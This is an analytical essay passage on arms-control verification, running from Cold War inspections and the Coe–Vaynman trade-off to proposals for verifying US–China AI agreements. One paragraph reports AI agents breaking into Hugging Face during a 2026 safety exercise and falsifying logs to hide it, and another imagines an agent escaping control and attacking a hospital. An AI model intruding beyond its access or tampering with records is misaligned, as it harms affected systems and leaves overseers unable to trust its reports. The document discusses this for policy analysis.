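Apart from the withdrawals, the agencies gave three reasons for the longer warning. Soviet planners thought NATO had become stronger, American analysts better understood how Soviet forces would prepare for war, and the peacetime readiness of those forces had changed. Paul Wolfowitz, an under secretary of defense, also credited better intelligence collection. None of these explanations includes the Stockholm inspections. Western officers who watched Soviet exercises may have improved the analysts' understanding, but the agencies did not credit them. The timing also makes a large role for inspection less likely, because the agencies changed their estimate 14 months before the CFE Treaty was ready to sign and nearly two years before START.

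The agencies could also check Gorbachev's withdrawals without a right to inspect them. By September 1989 they had counted the removal of at least 2,700 of the 5,300 tanks he had promised to take out of Eastern Europe, and three of the six tank divisions. They also noticed that the remaining divisions were receiving more artillery, and that the army was not destroying the withdrawn tanks as Soviet spokesmen had said it would. Gorbachev made their work easier by announcing numbers and a deadline. A rival can therefore narrow an estimate with a public promise, if the promise is specific enough for other countries to check by satellite.

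Gorbachev's political decisions led to both more inspection and smaller forces, which makes inspection look more effective than it was. The CIA's *Trends and Developments in Warsaw Pact Theater Forces and Doctrine*, a joint estimate from February 1989, attributed the cuts mainly to Gorbachev's need to move resources into the civilian economy and called the resulting change in the agencies' forecast dramatic. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency dissented because he thought further large cuts were less likely than his colleagues did.

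American political leaders lowered the planning case without waiting for a new estimate. President George H. W. Bush ordered a 2 percent cut in military spending for 1991, and his defense secretary told the services to prepare for $155 billion in further cuts over the next three years. The agencies had not yet finished their new reviews of Soviet forces. Senator Sam Nunn complained that the cuts were "not based on a current threat assessment". He also pointed out that early in 1988 analysts had noticed the trends behind the longer warning time, but that nobody had told Congress or adjusted the budget.

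Inspection also played little part in the largest change in alert levels. In September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, Bush took American bombers off alert, along with 450 missiles already due to be retired under START. Gorbachev responded with similar steps. The two governments had no agreed way to verify most of what they promised that autumn.

### Inspection without friendly politics

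New START is a better test of inspection by itself, because inspectors kept visiting Russian and American bases for six years after Russia seized Crimea. They could find out how many warheads a missile carried, which satellite images could not show. Suppose satellite images show 100 silos, each holding a missile that can carry six warheads. The worst case is 600 warheads. If inspectors choose missiles at random and keep finding three warheads on each, the most likely total is 300, although the rival could add the other 300 later.

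General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told the Senate in 2010 that without the New START treaty the United States would have to use worst-case analysis to decide what forces it needed. He was arguing for ratification, but this is unusually direct testimony from a planner that inspection allowed him to assume less than the worst. The public record does not show how much inspection changed any force requirement. The Pentagon's concern also shifted to weapons outside the treaty. In its 2018 nuclear review, the department justified a new low-yield warhead and a new sea-launched cruise missile largely by pointing to Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which inspectors had no right to count.

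New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in March 2020 and never resumed. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the treaty's limit. It suspended its participation in February 2023, and by early 2024 the State Department could no longer confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit, though it saw no sign of a large breach. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits New START and the abandoned INF, Open Skies and CFE treaties with making East-West competition more predictable. The evidence supports this better than the stronger claim that the treaties made planners less fearful.

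### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

Rivals accept little inspection, even though it could narrow an estimate. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because an inspector who learns enough to verify an agreement may also learn enough to attack. Monitoring under an arms control agreement must therefore be good enough at detecting cheating to deter it, but must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it has learned.

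Their mathematical model shows when both conditions can hold. Let q be the chance that a secret weapons program succeeds within a year, and t the chance that monitors detect it if it does not. Let B be the most that the other side can offer for keeping the agreement, G the gain from a successful program, and c the program's cost. Ignoring the lower value of future gains, cheating does not pay if

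(q + t(1 − q))B ≥ qG − c.

The left side is the chance that the cheating is exposed multiplied by what the cheater would then lose. Suppose B = 20, G = 100 and c = 2. If the program has a 10 percent chance of success in a year, monitors need at least a 33 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20 percent, they need nearly 88 percent. Now suppose that any inspection thorough enough to detect more than 60 percent of cheating would also reveal how to destroy the inspected state's forces. The two countries could then agree to limit the program with a 10 percent chance of success, but not the one with a 20 percent chance.

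The model implies that an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, if inspection revealed only whether a state was cheating. In practice, the facilities inspectors need to see usually contain other secrets. Early in the INF negotiations, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. American officials later realized they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms, and the CIA recommended giving up inspections. The two sides eventually settled for continuous monitoring of one factory in each country. A sensor at the Soviet factory could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there.

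Iraq shows how a worst-case assessor can misread a refusal. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had placed agents among earlier inspectors. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide. According to Coe and Vaynman, this conclusion contributed to the invasion of 2003.

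Some states refuse inspection because it would make them look weaker. In 1932, after years of tight budgets under the Ten Year Rule, the British Admiralty opposed international inspection because it would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Ministers also feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. Inspection might have made foreign estimates of British strength more accurate, but Britain preferred those estimates to be too high.

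### Objections to the trade-off

One objection is that Coe and Vaynman start too late in the process. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be willing in principle to make a deal before it matters whether they can verify it. The INF case gives this some support. Soviet leaders became willing to accept inspectors partly because they decided their generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence, even though Soviet missile factories were no less sensitive than before. Coe and Vaynman count this as a change in how severe the leaders thought the trade-off was, but a political change had produced that new view.

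Governments also disagree about how much doubt they can tolerate. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The inspections were meant to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, but both numbers were political judgments, and no seismologist had calculated that three were too few or seven enough. That year's treaty did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Daley draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of these disputes, in which opponents of a test ban could treat any remaining way to cheat as a reason to reject one. Coe and Vaynman reply that such opponents succeed only because fear of spying rules out the inspections that would satisfy them.

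Better technology may not remove the problem either. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can help a state check an agreement, but can also help it gain a military advantage from what it collects. A neutral inspectorate could limit its reports to whether a state had complied, but each side would have to trust it to report honestly and keep the other side's spies out. The CIA's penetration of the inspections in Iraq gives governments good reason to doubt that an inspectorate could keep spies out.

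### What inspectors could learn about AI

Outsiders can already see some of a rival's AI program. An agreement could add to this, but mostly on the physical side.

| Part of the program | What outsiders can see now | What an agreement could add | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers and power | Buildings, cooling and grid connections | Records of when chips ran large jobs | Small sites, and work divided among many sites |
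| Chips | Company accounts and some trade records | A registry and random audits | Smuggled or domestic chips that nobody registered |
| Open-weight models | The trained model itself | How much compute it took | Improved versions kept private |
| Unpublished models | Leaks and company claims | Test results from outside evaluators | Models the developer does not submit |
| Algorithms | Published research | Very little that a laboratory would willingly reveal | Most recent gains in efficiency |
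| Military use | Tenders, parades and some exercises | Notice and observation of exercises | Classified software and how units have set it up |

Even an exact count of a rival's chips would leave much of the uncertainty about its AI. In the earlier example, an assessor multiplied four equally uncertain factors to estimate how many large training runs a rival could complete in a year. The median was one run, with a one in ten chance of more than four. If inspection confirmed the median estimate of the number of chips, three uncertain factors would remain, and the number of runs with a one in ten chance of being exceeded would fall only from four to about 3.3 (2 raised to the power √3). For an assessor who had used the highest plausible value for every factor, the estimate would fall from 16 runs to 8. Inspection therefore helps most when planners have combined several cautious guesses.

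### Proposals for verifying AI

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with compute because large training runs need many chips and a lot of power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. States would give each advanced chip a unique identity, record who owned it and audit a random sample. Data centers would report how their chips were used without revealing the computations themselves. For example, an auditor could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that did not respond in time might be running an undeclared training run. Only countries that accepted the rules could import the best chips.

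That incentive looked stronger in 2024 than it does now, because Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying even the H200s that Washington licensed. China would also have to declare its existing chips, including the smuggled ones, which could expose the smugglers. Underreporting them would start a dispute like the one over Soviet tanks in 1990.

Daley considers a less ambitious agreement, in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute but would not have to limit their programs. Laboratories and data centers would keep records that nobody could alter without detection. A joint technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and request access when the two did not match. He thinks such a deal is plausible only if neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. If the leader expects that, it has little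 reason to warn its rival.

Several parts of this scheme are untested:

- Nobody knows whether records can prove compliance against a determined state without revealing much else. A series of harmless-looking reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but not across a whole agreement.
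- A state could divide a training run among companies or countries, and the inspectors would need a rule for adding the pieces together.
- Better algorithms can make a threshold obsolete. By Cunningham's estimate, Kimi K3 fell well short of the 10²⁶ operations that Belfield describes as the usual threshold, so it would not have required a declaration.
- Models can also gain abilities after training, when developers let them spend more compute on each answer.
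- If inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has copied the finished model, they have learned about the threat too late to stop it.

Another problem is that AI agents can now tamper with records. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to conceal this by falsifying logs. The records in Daley's scheme would have to be secure against tampering by the AI systems they were meant to monitor.

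Daley proposes that laboratories, chipmakers and scientists from both countries begin joint tests before governments settle their positions. An international group of seismologists did this for the nuclear test ban, but the work took two decades. AI developers might replace their methods many times in that period.

### Outside evaluators

Evaluators who test a model before its release can learn things about it that they could not learn by counting chips. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have let American and British government institutes test some of their models in this way. An evaluator working inside a laboratory could also see failed safety tests, internal versions, and how staff use a model before the public knows it exists.

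The value of a model evaluation to a rival's assessor depends on what the evaluators publish and whom they answer to. If they report that an American model can break into defended networks, analysts in Beijing will raise their minimum estimate of American capability. A report that no model in the laboratory can do so should lower the maximum estimate, but only if Beijing believes it. A Chinese planner has little reason to trust testers who work for the American government or need an American company's permission to enter. American analysts would be just as doubtful of Chinese testers. Neither government has announced an arrangement for its own evaluators to enter the other's laboratories.

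### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China made a more limited start after President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

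On November 10 the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods would help each side interpret the other's published results without revealing anything about unpublished models, but exchanging them may still require some trust. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarizes a study of American nuclear safety cooperation, which found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

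Unlike inspection, the incident channel is meant for warning the other government about accidents. If an American AI agent escaped its controls and attacked a Chinese hospital, a prompt warning could keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an act of war. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

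Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies to these warnings too. A government that reports a runaway agent admits that its models can break into networks and that it cannot fully control them. Triolo expected how long the channel lasted to depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

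Trump and Xi went slightly further when they met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. The understanding has no public definition of a major operation and no means of verification. An inspector could watch an officer approve a strike in an exercise, but would not know whether the same software could act alone in a war.

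### Whether any of this has reached military planning

By late November 2026, neither government had publicly changed a military estimate, program or alert level because of the dialogue. Bessent's department led the American side of the talks and also helped write that month's rule restricting Chinese access to chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent said keeping the American lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

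The dialogue was only two months old, so the lack of visible change is weak evidence that it has failed. American analysts noticed changes in Soviet forces in early 1988 but did not complete a new estimate of warning time until September 1989. Those analysts, however, could count divisions and track tanks. The agreements of 2026 have so far given military planners no comparable information about AI. Until they do, a planner who judges a rival by its capability has no new reason to lower the estimate.
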